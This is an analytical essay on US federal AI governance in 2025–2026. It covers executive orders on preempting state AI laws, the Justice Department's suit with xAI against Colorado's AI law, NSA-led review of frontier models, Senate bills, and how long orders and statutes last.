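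Trump's order of 11 December 2025 doesn't try to cancel any state law. It instead tells officials to use four other routes, which the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out:

- *Lawsuits.* The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- *Money.* States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose some of the funds left in a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allowed. Agencies were also to consider withholding other grants unless a state promised not to enforce its law.
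- *Agencies.* The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- *Congress.* Trump's advisers were to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

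Each route has legal limits. Trump suggested, among other grounds for lawsuits, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms were in other states. An agency can't attach conditions to a grant unless Congress has authorised them. An FTC policy statement gives only the agency's opinion, which judges can reject.

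The Federal Communications Commission has already lost a similar case. It repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and declared that states could not replace them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck down the declaration because an agency with no power to regulate a subject has no power to stop states from regulating it. California's net neutrality law later took effect. The commission would therefore have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI models before it could stop states from regulating them.

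Grants could stop a state from enforcing its AI law even if the federal government never defeats that law in court. A state that promises not to enforce its law in return for a grant still has the law, but companies there can ignore it for as long as the grant lasts.

### A cancelled settlement

In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce detailed product reviews for customers to post as if they were genuine. The settlement had barred Rytr from selling a service for generating reviews. Trump's AI Action Plan had earlier directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

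Andrew Ferguson, who by then chaired the FTC, had voted against the case in 2024. He objected to holding a company liable for a tool with lawful uses just because some customers might misuse it. That is a respectable legal position, but the executive approach relies on agencies like the FTC to apply existing law to AI, so it can do less when they read that law narrowly.

### The AI Litigation Task Force in Colorado

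Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. In her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), she repeated Trump's complaint that 50 different regulatory regimes are especially hard on start-ups.

The Justice Department first went to court against a state AI law on 24 April, when it joined a suit that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against Colorado two weeks earlier. Colorado's was the only state AI law that Trump's December order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law would have required companies to take care that AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate.

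The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on preemption. If a hiring model recommended fewer women than men, even though nobody designed it to, the developer might have had to adjust it under Colorado's law. The department regarded such adjustments as discrimination in themselves. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

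No judge has decided whether that is right. xAI, the department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might rewrite the law, and a magistrate judge then paused enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The original had required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, as Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) explains, but those duties, due to start on 30 June, never took effect.

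The lawsuit probably made Colorado's legislature act sooner, but it was not the only pressure. Legislators had already postponed the law once, and Polis had reservations about it when he signed it in 2024.

The replacement law still requires companies to notify consumers, explain adverse outcomes and provide human review, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. McDermott expects xAI and the department to challenge this law too. It is due to take effect in January 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it by then. LawFuel points out that the court's pause on enforcement also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on a motion by xAI. xAI need not file that motion until the state has finished its detailed rules.

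Cooper, Weaver and colleagues suggest in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the Justice Department's move could encourage private companies to challenge other states' laws. Such challenges may not always succeed. A judge refused xAI's request to block a Californian law that makes developers disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

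### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 went in the other direction. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from the president's largely hands-off approach. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) described it as his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also disclaims any enforceable rights in the order, so a developer that takes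 part can't sue to hold the government to it.

An earlier draft asked for more, giving officials up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He told reporters he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports.

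Biden's order and Trump's both aimed to show officials what a new model could do. Biden's required developers to hand over their test results but not the model itself. Officials can test the model themselves under Trump's order, which would probably tell them much more, but only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service warns that this voluntary design could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part. Biden's threshold was also public, set as a number of computing operations, whereas the test that the National Security Agency uses under Trump's order is classified.

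In August, five Democratic senators complained about the standards for judging a model's security risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, calls the government's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard.

### A bill stopped by one senator

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had already proposed a compulsory version. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*, reports that Warner's bill would have required the government to test the most advanced models before deployment but left incident reporting by companies voluntary.

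On 29 September, the day Trump signed the Accord, one senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if none of its 100 members objects, so a single objection doesn't show how the others would have voted. The reviews did not become law, though the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way.

A rival bill from Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, may have had better prospects. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* considered it the only safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

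### One unit for prosecutions and for suits against states

Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, also opposed new AI laws. "We don't need it," he said (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In an internal memo of 13 October, Blanche merged the AI Litigation Task Force into the new task force that prosecutes AI crime. Stanciuc reports that the combined unit will also be the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force at the White House.

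The merger makes sense if existing criminal law is enough, as Blanche believes, because the same lawyers can then both prosecute people who misuse AI and oppose state rules they consider unnecessary. By prosecuting cases, they would also learn where existing law falls short, which ought to make them more careful about which state rules they oppose.

CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* notes that the campaign against state laws has opponents in both parties. They have reason to be uneasy, because the unit might one day have to investigate xAI, its ally in the Colorado case. Large departments often deal with a company as both partner and suspect, and they can assign different lawyers to each job, but here the same two officials lead both efforts. Another developer might wonder whether prosecutors would treat it differently if it supported a state's law.

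### The case for a single national standard

The administration's main argument is that AI companies sell to the whole country and should have one set of rules. Suppose a start-up sells software that screens job applicants, and each state requires its own yearly assessment, which costs $20,000. The assessments for all 50 states would cost $1 million a year. That could ruin a company with ten employees, though Google could easily afford it. Even if the rules were similar, the start-up would need lawyers to check the differences.

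There is also a democratic argument. If developers build one model for the whole country, the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone, even though Texans, for example, can't vote for California's legislators. Federal officials also know things that states don't, such as the results of classified tests and what foreign spies are trying to steal.

These are good reasons for a national standard, and Congress has accepted similar ones before. When it displaced many state safety requirements for medical devices in 1976, it also had the Food and Drug Administration examine the riskiest devices before sale. It has similarly replaced state safety rules for airlines with federal ones.

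Trump's December order seemed to have the same exchange in mind. He wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a minimally burdensome standard, and that he would curb the worst state laws until then. In March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework. Warner thought it took some steps in the right direction but lacked substance (Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026)). According to Pillsbury, members of both parties released a draft bill around the start of June that would have created a federal system and temporarily suspended certain state laws.

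Blanche's position is harder to reconcile with that plan, because if the country needs no new AI law, it will not get a new national standard. He could answer that existing law already applies equally in every state and is the only standard companies need. But Congress would have to enact that view in a statute before it could displace SB 53.

The cost argument is strongest against laws like Colorado's, which covered ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions, and much weaker against the nearly identical safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which largely spare small companies.

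### What the administration has added

Despite federal withdrawal, a large frontier developer in California now has more legal obligations concerning catastrophic risk than it had under Biden. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the administration has not stopped New York's and Illinois's laws from taking effect in January 2027.

The administration has also asked for more as AI has become more capable. It now has two task forces on AI, and six companies have agreed to engage outside auditors by the end of December, a step order 14110 never required. Smalley reports that the Justice Department's December guidance came during a backlash from the public and some Republican lawmakers against the hands-off approach. That backlash and the July attack on Hugging Face may each explain part of the change.

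None of these additions by itself creates a duty that a court could enforce against a company. The Super Intelligence Force is also meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The administration has therefore asked more of the largest developers while reducing their obligations under federal law.

### How long orders and statutes last

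A president can cancel an order alone, but only Congress can repeal a federal statute. Measures from the past three years show how much the number of people who must agree can vary:

| Measure | Introduced | Undone | Whose agreement it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025, after 448 days | The new president |
| Colorado's first AI law | 17 May 2024 | 14 May 2026, after 727 days | Both houses of the state legislature and the governor |
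| FTC settlement with Rytr | December 2024 | December 2025, after about a year | The agency's commissioners |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026, after 18 days | The commerce secretary |

Colorado's law lasted longest but never took effect, whereas companies had to report under Executive Order 14110 for about a year. A statute is easiest to undo before it takes effect, because legislatures often give businesses time to prepare and opponents can use that time to lobby or sue.

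A president can also decline to enforce a statute, but can't repeal it. On the day he revoked order 14110, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law, in effect since the day before, that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner gave up control. He kept extending the reprieve for a year. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February 2025, because a later administration could have fined them up to $5,000 for each user. If the ban had been an executive order, they would have had nothing to fear once Trump revoked it. In January 2026 the owner handed control of the American business to a new, mostly American-owned venture.

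Durability is a disadvantage when a rule is bad or likely to go out of date, as a threshold based on computing power is. A president who inherits a poor executive order can quickly replace it.

A formal regulation lasts longer than an executive order and is easier to update than a statute. Officials who want to repeal one must usually repeat the rulemaking process and give good reasons. When Ronald Reagan's administration tried to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the administration had not adequately explained its decision. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule before January 2025, Trump would probably have needed months to repeal it. His June order asks officials to design a voluntary framework rather than a regulation, so the next president could end the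 government's early access to new models as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reports.
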